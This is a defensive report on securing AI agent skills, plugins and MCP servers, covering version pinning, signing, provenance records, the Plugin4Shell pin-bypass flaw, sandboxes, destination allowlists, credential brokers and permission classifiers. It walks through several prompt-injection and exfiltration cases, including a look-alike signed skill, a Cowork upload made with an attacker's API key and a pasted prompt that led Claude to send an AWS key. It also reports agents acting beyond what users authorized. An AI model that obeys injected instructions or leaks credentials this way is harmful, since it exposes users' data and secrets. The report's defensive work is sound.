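An agent usually can't verify that a user has permission to test a system. The user can falsely claim to have it, and a skill's author can write in the skill that every user does. Even an honest tester can cause harm if the agent goes beyond the systems the contract covers.

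Banning these skills would inconvenience testers, who tend to follow rules, more than criminals, who can get the underlying tools elsewhere. But these skills also supply expertise, and the agent carries out much of the attack, so an attacker needs less ability. Liu and colleagues cite the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which they say used agent skills and ran 80% to 90% autonomously.

The case for open publication is strongest for skills that look for weaknesses and report them, and weaker for skills that go on to break in. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of risky skills, makes a similar distinction when selecting test cases, based on whether an action is authorized and whether the skill stops at a dry run, plan, draft or report.

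Attackers can also misuse tools not made for security testing, such as a company's internal agent that can make payments. Checking such a tool for malicious code would not prevent theft, because the danger comes from what the tool can access and who can give it instructions.

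## What do fixed versions, signatures and provenance records guarantee?

A review is useful only if people run the files the reviewer saw. Programs can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file gives a different hash. A reviewer can record a skill's hash, and anyone who installs the skill later can compute the hash again and compare the two. If they match, the files are identical, no matter who delivered them.

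### Pinning a version

Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, hashes each file, then a list of the files in each folder, and finally a record called a commit. The commit contains the top folder's hash, the author, the date and the hash of the previous commit. Since each hash depends on the ones before it, the commit's own 40-character hash fixes every file in the repository and its whole history.

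To replace files without changing their hash, an attacker would have to find others that produce the same 160-bit number. That takes about 2^160 attempts, or some 5 × 10²² years at a billion billion attempts per second. It is much easier for an author to create two versions with the same hash in advance. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, the method Git uses by default. Git now refuses files that show traces of this technique.

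Pinning means recording the exact version of an asset that somebody reviewed, so that agents install only that version. With Git, the record should be a commit hash, because branch names and tags can come to refer to different code. A branch name refers to the latest commit on the branch. Tags, which are version labels such as v1.2.0, can be deleted and created again for a different commit (Docker, 2025). In March 2025, an attacker redirected most of the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on that over 23,000 GitHub projects used in their automated builds. The tags then led to code that printed the projects' secrets in their build logs. Projects that had pinned the add-on to an earlier commit hash kept the harmless code.

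Plugin catalogs don't always use such pins. According to GitHub's *CLI plugin reference*, a marketplace for the coding agent Copilot can list a plugin by commit hash but doesn't have to.

A pin also covers only the repository. If a pinned skill includes an instruction to install the latest version of an npm package, the package's author can still change what runs. Programmers handle this with a lockfile, which records an exact version and hash for every package a project needs, including the packages that those packages need. But a lockfile doesn't affect an install instruction in the prose of SKILL.md.

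A hash also does not show who made a commit. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that attackers exploited gaps in pinning on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds, to disguise malicious commits. One known gap is that GitHub stores a project's forks together with the original, so a program can fetch a stranger's commit from a fork through the original project's address. Before approving a change to a pin, a reviewer should therefore check that the new commit is on one of the project's own branches.

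### Plugin4Shell

Even a correct pin works only if the agent enforces it. In May 2026, AIR found that the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit from Git but didn't check that what they received matched the pin. AIR told the companies in June and published the flaw in September as Plugin4Shell.

The attack works because a Git branch can have the same name as a 40-character commit hash. When it does, the Git command that the agents used to switch versions chooses the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could create a branch named after the pinned hash, put malicious code in it and make it the repository's default branch. Making it the default matters because Git normally sets up only the default branch when it copies a repository. An agent that installed the plugin would then get the malicious code, while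 its records still showed the reviewed commit.

Gemini CLI had a variant of the same flaw. It fetched the right commit and then switched to FETCH_HEAD, Git's temporary name for what it has just fetched. If the repository's default branch was also named FETCH_HEAD, Git switched to that branch instead of the fetched commit.

The hash was sound in both cases, and the problem AIR found can be fixed with one line of code. After switching versions, the agent uses Git to check which commit is actually in the folder and stops the installation unless it matches the pin.

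| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June 2026 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported as of late September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

Users had little chance to learn about the flaw from the companies. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes and don't mention this one. As of 18 September, none of the four companies had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number. Many organizations rely on CVE numbers to find software they need to update. In October, GitHub's documentation still described pinned plugins as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves".

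AIR calls Plugin4Shell a zero-click attack because an agent that installs updates automatically can fetch the malicious code without its user doing anything. AIR also says that millions of agents were affected, but that number probably refers to everyone who uses the four products. Far fewer people were exposed in practice, because an attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin that the victim used. The version that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot also fails on code hosts that reject branch names shaped like hashes. AIR's account implies that GitHub, which most of the public marketplaces link to, is one of these hosts. The Gemini CLI variant didn't have this limit.

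AIR argues that no marketplace can fully solve the problem because the agent interprets the pin. This is true of marketplaces that link to other people's repositories, but Copilot's catalog format also accepts plugins stored in the marketplace's own repository. If a company copies reviewed plugins there, an outside author can't affect them by creating a misleading branch, so copying them is a reasonable precaution for Copilot users until Microsoft releases a fix.

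### Signatures and Sigstore

A digital signature adds evidence of who published a file. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these contents, but not who that person is or whether the contents are safe.

Traditional signing requires publishers to guard a private key for years, and many individual authors would lose theirs or leave it where a thief could copy it. Sigstore, a free signing service run by an open-source project, avoids long-lived keys. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* outlines the system, which works as follows when an author signs a new version of an MCP server:

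1. The author's signing program creates a new pair of keys.
2. The author logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub or Google, and the provider sends proof of the login to Sigstore.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that account. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. The program hashes the file, signs the hash with the private key and then discards the key.
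5. The signature and certificate go into a public log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or delete old ones.
6. A user's program later hashes the file it received, checks the signature, and confirms from the log that the author signed while the certificate was valid. It then compares the account in the certificate with the account the user expected.

The last comparison is easy to leave out, but a program that skips it and accepts any valid signature will accept an attacker's, because attackers can log in and sign files too. Publishers can also search the public log for signatures made in their name without their knowledge.

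Signatures are only as reliable as the accounts behind them. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that the Copilot agent that runs on GitHub's servers now signs every commit it makes, and GitHub marks these commits as "Verified". The mark shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. If a prompt injection misled the agent into adding a backdoor, the agent would sign that commit too.

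A signature also covers only what the publisher signed. The genuine Notepad++ updater used in the TrojanPony campaign had a valid signature, but it didn't cover the malicious file that the updater loaded. Skills and models consist of many files that work together, so their publishers need to sign the whole set.

### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, writes the names and hashes into a list, and signs the list. After downloading the model, a user runs the tool to hash the files again and compare them with the list. The check fails if any file has been changed, removed or added. NVIDIA has signed the models in its own catalog this way since March 2025. The tool works on any folder, so skill authors could use it too.

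Signing a model's folder protects the chat template and loading code as well as the weights, provided the folder contains them all. Signatures are less useful for the compressed GGUF copies that many people run at home. Compression changes the files, so the original developer's signature no longer matches, and the volunteer who made the copy has to sign it instead. The user then knows which volunteer published the copy but can't tell from the signature whether the volunteer changed the template. Even the original developer's signature doesn't rule out backdoored weights, since a developer whose training data was poisoned would sign the resulting model without knowing about the backdoor.

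### Records of how software was built

People often install a package or container image (a bundle with everything a program needs to run) that the author uploads separately from the readable source code on GitHub. A malicious author can publish harmless source code and build the package from different code. An intruder in an honest author's build system can also add code to the package that isn't in the published source.

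An attestation can reveal the difference. According to Stacklok, an attestation has two parts: a subject, which identifies the software by its hash, and a predicate, which contains the claims about it. For a build, the claims include the source repository, the exact commit, the build instructions, and when and where the build ran. The build system signs the attestation.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for judging how far to trust provenance records. Its first build level requires only that a record exists, so an author could write a false one. At the second level, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which makes it hard to alter afterwards. At the third, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another and keep its signing keys out of reach of the code it builds. This protects the record even if the project's build instructions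 are malicious.

Build records would have helped people check postmark-mcp, the npm package that secretly copied users' email. An accurate record would have shown that the package didn't come from Postmark's repository, and a missing record would have been a warning if Postmark had routinely published them for its own software. Build records help less when an attacker changes the source itself, as the TrojanPony attackers did with a stolen token. If one of the altered projects had then built a new version in its usual way, the build record would have correctly linked the malware to the real developer's repository.

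Detecting the takeover of an abandoned account requires checking more than the repository's name. Certificates for builds on GitHub contain that name and a permanent number that GitHub assigned to the repository. If a stranger registers the old account name and creates a repository with the old name, new certificates contain the same name but a different number. The settings that Stacklok publishes for checking GitHub's own MCP server include the repository's address and build file but not the number. A check based on the address alone might accept a new owner's builds.

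Most skills consist of text and scripts that run as written, so they don't need a build. For them, a commit hash provides most of what a build record would. Attestations are more useful for MCP servers, which people usually install as packages or container images.

### Component inventories

An inventory, or software bill of materials (SBOM), lists a product's components and their versions. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe models and datasets. Publishers can attach an inventory as a signed attestation, so users know who made the list and which release it describes.

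Inventories are most useful after someone discovers a problem. When Koi found the hidden copying in postmark-mcp 1.0.16, a company with complete inventories could have searched them for that package and version within minutes. Without them, it would have had to search each employee's computer.

But an inventory can be incomplete. Programs usually build one from lockfiles and package lists, so they can miss a package that appears only in the instructions in SKILL.md. The operator of a remote MCP server can change its components without telling customers. Matching an inventory against public lists of flaws also finds only the flaws that someone has listed. A company that searched by CVE number in mid-September wouldn't have found its vulnerable copies of Claude Code or Codex.

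### What registries and catalogs check

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry lists publicly available servers but doesn't host their code. According to its documentation, the registry was still in preview in May 2026 and meant mainly as a source for other marketplaces.

The registry checks that publishers control the name they use. Each server's name starts with either a GitHub account, as in io.github.username/server, or a web domain written backwards, as in com.example/server. To show that they control the name, publishers log in to GitHub or add a code to the domain's settings or website.

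This would have stopped the developer of postmark-mcp from listing it under Postmark's domain, but they could still have used their own GitHub account name followed by "postmark-mcp". A user who looked only at the last part might not have noticed. Anyone who buys a domain after it expires can also pass the check.

The registry leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm, which host the files, and to the marketplaces that use its data. Its maintainers can remove malicious servers, but they expect marketplaces to collect new data only about once an hour, so a removed server could stay visible in those marketplaces for a while.

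Since late 2025, Docker has required a commit pin for every MCP server in its catalog that it builds itself, and an automatic check rejects entries without one. Docker then signs the finished container image with its own key and labels it with the commit, so users can confirm that Docker built the image and find the source it used. They have to trust Docker's build system, but they don't need to verify hundreds of separate authors' signatures. Docker also labels each server as coming from a known publisher or from the community.

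Stacklok's ToolHive, which runs MCP servers in containers, checks evidence from each server's own project. Its registry records which repository and build instructions each image should come from, and ToolHive compares these with the image's signature and attestation before starting the server. By default, a failed check produces only a warning. For serious use, Stacklok recommends the strict setting, which blocks the server. The lenient default makes it easier to start using verification, but people in a hurry may well ignore the warning, and nobody may see it if the server runs in the background.

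In August 2026, GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Cursor's developer Anysphere published a common standard for plugins, which are packages that contain skills and MCP servers (GitHub, *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, 2026). Google joined the same day as a core maintainer. The standard lets users install one plugin in many different agents, which also helps attackers. GitHub's list of the fields in a plugin's description file includes the author and source repository but no hash or signature. Plugin authors fill in these fields themselves, so an impostor can enter another company's name. Marketplaces can still pin the plugin in their catalogs, and publishers can sign it separately.

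Some agents also find and use other agents through a protocol called Agent2Agent (A2A). Each agent publishes a card, a small file with its name, abilities and web address. A2A allows publishers to sign their cards but doesn't require it. The signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the publisher signed it. The agent at that address can still behave differently from its description, much as a remote MCP server can change what its tools do.

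### A signed skill from a look-alike publisher

Suppose a company called Acme sells accounting software and publishes skills for it. An attacker registers the GitHub account acme-official and a web domain similar to Acme's, then publishes a skill for preparing invoices. SKILL.md contains an instruction to read the current tax rules on a page at that domain before each invoice. The attacker signs the skill and supplies a build record. The page shows correct tax rules until many people have installed the skill, and then the attacker adds an instruction to upload the user's customer list. This example adds a look-alike publisher and a signature to the method of AIR's landing-page experiment.

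Attackers do imitate well-known names in this way. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a Cursor extension that used the Claude Code brand and gave an intruder lasting remote access to the user's machine.

| Check | What it correctly confirms | Why the attack still works |
|---|---|---|
| Commit pin, enforced by the agent | The files are the ones the reviewer saw | The attacker doesn't change the files |
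| Sigstore signature | The account acme-official signed the files | The account belongs to the attacker |
| SLSA build record | The files came from acme-official's repository | The attacker owns the repository |
| Component inventory | The skill includes certain packages | The harmful text is on a web page |
| MCP Registry-style name check | The publisher controls the account or domain | The attacker registered both |
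| Review of every update | The updates so far look harmless | The page changes without an update |

The skill passes every check, and all the results are correct. But no check confirms that acme-official is the company the user has in mind, that the web page will stay the same, or that following the skill's instructions is in the user's interest. A marketplace that sums up these results as "verified" could make the attack more effective, because many users will take the word to mean "safe".

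Signature checks could stop the impostor if the user's program already had the name of the real Acme's account. The user could get that name from Acme's website, or a catalog operator could look it up once for everyone, as Stacklok did for the servers in ToolHive's registry. Either way, someone has to identify the right account first. Docker's "known publisher" label helps with this, but a missing label is only a weak warning, because many honest authors are unknown.

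The outside page needs a different solution, such as storing a copy of the tax rules in the skill's folder, where the pin and signature would cover it too.

Signing is useful even when it doesn't prevent an attack. Once someone exposes the invoice skill, investigators can search for everything else that acme-official signed, and marketplaces can remove it all. The attacker can open a new account, but has to build up a reputation again. Signatures and hashes also protect honest publishers whose files someone might alter on the way to users.

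### Pinning and security updates

Pinning an asset to a fixed version preserves its flaws as well as its reviewed code. People who had pinned postmark-mcp to a version before 1.0.16 would have avoided the hidden email copying. But a program pinned to an old release of MCP's official Python library would still have the flaw that lets malicious servers steal login credentials. Because of Plugin4Shell, people who relied on pinned plugins had to update their agents quickly for the pins to work.

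One compromise is to wait a set time before installing a new version, in the hope that someone else will notice an attack first. The JavaScript package manager pnpm added a setting for this in 2025. How long to wait depends on how quickly people find malware in that kind of asset. Researchers spotted the Python packages of the attacker known as Karli within hours, so a one-day delay would have kept them out. It would not have kept out Karli's skills, which stayed up for three weeks.

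Waiting a long time to install updates does little harm for a skill that consists only of writing advice, because such skills seldom need an urgent fix. Waiting is much riskier for an MCP server that accepts connections from the internet, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, then look for servers that still lack the fix. An operator of such a server should install security fixes quickly, preferably after checking what changed. A release note that calls an update a security fix isn't a good enough reason to skip the check, since an attacker with a stolen account can write that too.

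Docker tries to update quickly without giving up review. Every night, a program looks for new commits in the projects behind Docker's catalog and proposes a new pin for each server that has changed. Two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, examine the changes and write a report. A critical finding blocks the update, while findings of high or medium severity produce warnings. In December 2025, Docker's staff were still reading the reports, but the company planned to approve most updates automatically once it had adjusted the criteria.

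The reviewing agents are exposed to prompt injection, because a malicious author can leave instructions for them in comments or file names. Docker therefore runs them in containers without direct internet access or credentials. They can read a temporary copy of the code but can't change it, and the surrounding program keeps only their report and a list of risk labels. An attacker who misled a reviewer could still cause it to write a false report but couldn't use it to steal Docker's keys.

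By December 2025, the reviews had found several mistakes that affected security but nothing malicious. This is reassuring about the servers in the catalog, but it doesn't show how well the agents would recognize an attack. A one-line change like the one in postmark-mcp would be a hard test. If Docker automates approval, it will have to decide which warnings still need human review, and a rule that blocked only changes with critical findings could let one like this through.

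Copilot automatically updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a folder the user trusts. It updates plugins from other marketplaces automatically only if the user or the user's organization turns this on, and a project's own settings can't turn it on. Users get quick fixes from the source GitHub chose and more control over other plugins, but someone has to check those plugins for updates. Many skills never get a second version, so checking them is little work and users lose almost nothing by pinning them.

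## What limits the damage after installation?

Reviews, scanners and signatures all miss some harmful assets, so users should expect their agent to load one sometimes. The model may still not follow the asset's harmful instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* cites a benchmark in which prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. The success rate rose to 5% to 6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts, and a malicious skill gets a new attempt in every session that loads it.

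Containment restricts what the agent can reach, which limits the harm even when an attack succeeds in manipulating the model.

### One identity and one context

Containment follows the rule of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task needs. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder.

Agents break this rule by default, partly because a skill's scripts, a local MCP server and the agent's own commands all run under the user's account. The operating system therefore can't distinguish a formatting script from the user. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network access in its environment.

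Everything the agent loads shares one context, so even a program that kept separate permissions for each skill would often have trouble telling which skill caused an action. Pandey and colleagues call an agent that a skill turns against its user a "confused deputy", an old term for a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority.

Separate permissions for each skill could still be too broad. A calendar skill needs permission to delete events, but not when the user only asks what is scheduled for tomorrow. *SkillScope* (2026) therefore checks whether the current task permits and requires each action.

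### Permissions that a skill declares

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the skill format's specification has no rules for enforcing the optional tool list, so the list can't limit the damage.

SkillGuard enforces the permissions in each skill's manifest, a file that lists what the skill may do, such as read files or send data to a website. Before every tool call, SkillGuard works out which permission the call needs and checks whether the manifest includes it. A single shell command can do many things, so a second, read-only agent examines the command and any scripts it runs to see what other permissions they need.

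In one test, an attacker added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step ran a script that uploaded the user's document. The skill's manifest didn't list sending data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills on three agents, with one disguised and one obvious attack per skill. The last column of the table shows how often the agent also finished the user's task during the disguised attacks. Each cell gives the figure without SkillGuard first, then the figure with it.

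| Agent and model | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the number of successful attacks overall, but with it Codex failed about a fifth of the tasks it had completed before. On Claude Code, one fewer attack succeeded in each column. SkillGuard also increased the number of tokens used (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) by an average of 24.7%.

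The researchers automatically approved every permission in the manifest, which made the test harder for SkillGuard because a real user might have refused some. More importantly, two of the researchers wrote the manifests after reading the clean versions of the skills, which made the test easier. On a marketplace, the skill's author would normally write the manifest, and a malicious author could request web access. Reviewers would then have to notice that a document formatter doesn't need it.

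Permissions this broad also fail when the task involves sending something. Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RuntimeTickets*, ran SkillGuard on Claude Code with malicious skills whose legitimate job was to deliver a file. SkillGuard allowed every malicious upload the agent attempted, because it checked whether the command was allowed to send data but not where the data was going. Their percentages suggest very few runs, perhaps nine, but the reason for the failure would also apply to a larger test.

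### Sandboxes for files and programs

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach, whatever commands the model issues. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands and the programs they start write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. A malicious script therefore can't alter the user's other projects.

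Some files in the project folder are also off limits, including Claude Code's settings, its installed skills and its hooks, which are commands it runs automatically. A script that could edit these files could give itself more access the next time the agent started. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* proposes monitoring the agent's memory and configuration files for unauthorized changes. This should cause few problems, since no legitimate skill needs to change the agent's core memory without the user's knowledge.

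The sandbox has several gaps:

- It covers only shell commands. Claude's own file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access.
- Commands in the sandbox can read almost the whole computer by default, including files that contain credentials.
- If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may try to run it again outside. Claude Code normally asks the user first, but a rule that already allows the command also approves the second try.
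- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting.

Users can close the first gap by running the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access the folder the user selected but not the rest of the computer's files. This protects people who can't judge whether a shell command is safe.

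Stronger isolation has drawbacks. In Cowork's first version, the agent ran inside a virtual machine, so users couldn't use it when the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent out and left only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. Companies found that the software they use to detect attacks on employees' computers couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

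### Lists of allowed destinations

A program that can read secrets does less harm if it can't send them anywhere. Claude Code's sandbox blocks direct network connections and sends traffic through a proxy that checks each destination against a list of allowed addresses. The list starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user the first time a command needs a new address.

A sandbox that blocks connections to unapproved addresses would interrupt many of the attacks on skill users. A ClawHavoc command running in it couldn't download its malware or upload stolen files unless somebody approved the attackers' address. Network limits need file limits to be effective. Anthropic introduced the two together, and its documentation warns that an agent with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to regain network access.

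A list of approved addresses doesn't help when an attacker can receive data at one of them. Claude Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list. An outside researcher found an attack that used a malicious file in the user's folder. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to an approved address. Anthropic fixed this by adding a check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

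Large shared services pose the same problem. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, an add-on that restricts OpenClaw's access to files and the network. Its default list of allowed services includes GitHub, npm and Telegram, where anyone can open an account. Removing them would make the list safer but stop an agent from doing much ordinary programming work.

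Claude Code's proxy also relies on the address a program gives it and doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic. A malicious program can sometimes exploit this by naming an approved site while connecting to another on the same hosting service.

Gao and colleagues measured how much a fixed list of destinations misses. They ran malicious skills and their harmless counterparts on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, with two models. In each task, the agent had to deliver a file to a particular recipient, and the malicious skill tried to send something else as well. All the attempted uploads got through with no protection, and 75% still got through with the fixed list.

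The 75% is close to a worst case for such lists, because the test's list included stand-ins for the addresses that the attacks used most often. A list would do much better against an attacker using an unfamiliar server.

RuntimeTickets, the paper's own system, writes a narrower rule for each task. The user or the agent's software states who should receive the file, what kind of file it should be and how much may be sent. A language model turns this into a "ticket" and links each condition to the relevant lines of the skill. Ordinary code checks that the ticket grants nothing beyond the fixed list, freezes it, and compares every outgoing transfer with it. No attempted attack got through, even when it used the task's own recipient. Those uploads either exceeded the permitted amount or were held back because the program couldn't read them.

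RuntimeTickets blocked none of the harmless skills, while the fixed list blocked 5.7% of their runs. Agents delivered the right file in 68.4% of harmless runs with tickets and 66.7% without any protection, so the tickets didn't visibly make the agents less useful. But these tasks had a known recipient and a predictable result. Someone who asks an agent to research a topic and contact anyone relevant can't specify the recipients or the result in advance.

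### Keys that an agent can use but not read

Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's own password store, so programs in the virtual machine never receive them and can't leak them. The virtual machine instead gets a token that works only for the current session and has limited permissions. Anthropic can cancel this token without affecting the user's other logins. A thief who copied the token could do only what it permits, until it stopped working.

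Many services still issue only long-lived, powerful keys. A credential broker can protect these by using a key on the agent's behalf without revealing it. Claude Code can do this for commands in its sandbox. The command receives a random placeholder instead of the key. When the command sends a request to an approved service, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, requires each request to carry a signature made with the secret key, so the proxy signs AWS requests again with the real key.

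To set this up, users have to list the keys they want to protect, because Claude Code doesn't protect any by default. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic to make the replacement, which requires an experimental setting. On a Mac, Claude Code can replace keys in environment variables (settings that programs read when they start), but it blocks files that contain keys, so tools that need those files don't work in the sandbox.

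Users should also specify which service may receive each key. Otherwise the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to any approved address. If the attacker has an account at one of them, a script could send the placeholder there, and the real key would reach the attacker's account.

A broker prevents the theft of a key but not its misuse. If the broker lets a command manage a company's cloud storage, a malicious script can delete the stored files without reading the key. The key therefore needs narrow permissions too.

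### Asking a person first

Most agents can ask the user for approval before taking a risky step. This works when the request is clear and the user reads it. But a request to run a formatting script doesn't show everything the script will do, and people tire of answering requests.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. It says that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, though the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that they were careless, since most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked.

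One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% because commands could run within the sandbox's limits without approval. Users then have more time to review the remaining requests.

Another way to limit the damage is to have a model answer the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews actions such as shell commands and web requests. It makes a quick decision first, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. The full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user authorized. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such unauthorized actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

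Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn off all the prompts, and says it doesn't replace careful human review of important systems. A classifier that misses one theft in 18 is much better than no check, but an attacker who targets thousands of users would still steal from many of them.

Prompts and classifiers are especially unreliable when the user seems to have asked for the harmful action. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's AWS key file and send its contents to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of Anthropic's 25 repeat tests. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this, since nothing looked unusual to a classifier that judges actions by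 what the user requested.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Information-flow control labels the data an agent handles. The agent's software could mark an address as coming from an email and a contract as private, and keep those labels when the model combines the two. A rule could then stop text in a stranger's email from determining who receives the contract. The agent could still summarize the email, but it would have to ask before sending the contract to an address it found there.

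This would help with the 628 listings in Pandey and colleagues' sample that an outsider could exploit through prompt injection. Those skills could still access private data and send it out, as long as untrusted text controlled neither action.

This approach is harder to apply to a malicious skill, because skills only work if the agent follows their text. A workable rule might let a skill explain how to do a job but leave the choice of recipients and accounts to the user. Strict labels also spread quickly, because much of an agent's later work may depend on a single outside document it has read. The agent may then have to keep asking for permission.

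Some systems protect only the most important decisions. The auto mode classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it read, so an attacker's text can mislead the agent but can't directly influence the classifier. RuntimeTickets goes further and uses no model once the task has started.

A main agent can also send a second agent to read untrusted pages and return only specific facts, such as a date or a price. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts the second agent's report more than it would trust the original page.

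### Lists that a company controls

A company can decide which skills, plugins and MCP servers its employees' agents may load. An administrator can have each one reviewed, store a copy of the approved version and block everything else. This would keep out a look-alike skill that an employee found through a search. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which local MCP servers Claude Cowork users may run, and OpenClaw's built-in security audit warns users whose plugins load without a list of approved plugins.

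A list of approved assets doesn't stop harmful instructions that arrive another way. The employee in Anthropic's exercise, for example, hadn't installed anything. Settings in a shared project can also be dangerous. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let attackers' code run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted a folder. In the simplest case, opening a stranger's project automatically ran a hook that the stranger had added. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes such settings.

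Companies also need to control the environment agents run in. OpenAI requires its employees' Codex agents to run in a sandbox. Its network policy allows expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators of Claude Code can similarly require a sandbox, stop the program from starting without one and prevent commands from being retried outside it. They have to lock the list of allowed network addresses separately, or employees can add their own.

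If approval takes weeks, employees may copy a skill's text into a folder themselves, and the company then loses track of what its agents are using. A short list of useful, quickly reviewed skills may protect a company better than a strict process that people avoid.

### What three agents enforce by default

The three agents start with very different protections. The Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026. The other entries come from documentation and reports from later that year, except OpenClaw's approval rule, which comes from its May documentation.

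| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On, usually limited to the project folder | Off |
| Network access for commands | Unrestricted until the user turns on the sandbox | Off | Unrestricted |
| Approval | Asks before most commands and file changes | Asks when its approval policy requires it | Runs commands without asking |

Codex has the safest defaults of the three for someone who installs a stranger's skill. Its users can also make files that contain secrets unreadable, which suggests that the default setup leaves at least some of those files readable. Claude Code relies mainly on the user's answers to permission prompts until the user turns on the sandbox.

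OpenClaw calls its lack of prompts an intentional choice for a personal assistant that one trusted person controls. Its documentation advises users to treat skill folders as trusted code, which fits poorly with a public marketplace where almost anyone can publish. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, says that version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. Version 2.0 also stores credentials unencrypted.

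ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) reports a user's experiment in which an OpenClaw agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder. OpenClaw's own audit had already warned that sandboxing was off.

Even protections that are switched on can have flaws. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, two of them high-severity. In some cases, the agent's permission limits didn't carry over from one step of a request to the next. In others, OpenClaw checked one file or action and then used a different one. OpenClaw has fixed the flaws that needed fixing.

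### A formatting skill that steals a cloud key

Suppose a developer installs a skill that formats Word documents. Its script works, but it also reads the developer's AWS key from its default file and sends the key to an attacker's server. The developer asks the agent to format a report and approves the script. The table shows what happens as protection increases.

| Protection | What happens to the key | What the script can still do |
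|---|---|---|
| Full user access | The attacker gets it | Anything the developer can do |
| File sandbox that allows reading | The attacker gets it | Send out any file it can read |
| File sandbox that blocks the key file | The script can't read it | Send out the report and other readable files |
| File sandbox that allows reading, plus network limits | The script reads it but can't send it to the attacker's server | Damage files in the project, or send data through an approved site |
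| The same, with brokered credentials | The script gets only a placeholder | Use the key through the broker, if AWS is an approved address |

The report is formatted correctly every time, because formatting a document on the developer's computer needs neither the key nor the internet. These protections don't reduce usefulness for this task, although they take some work to set up.

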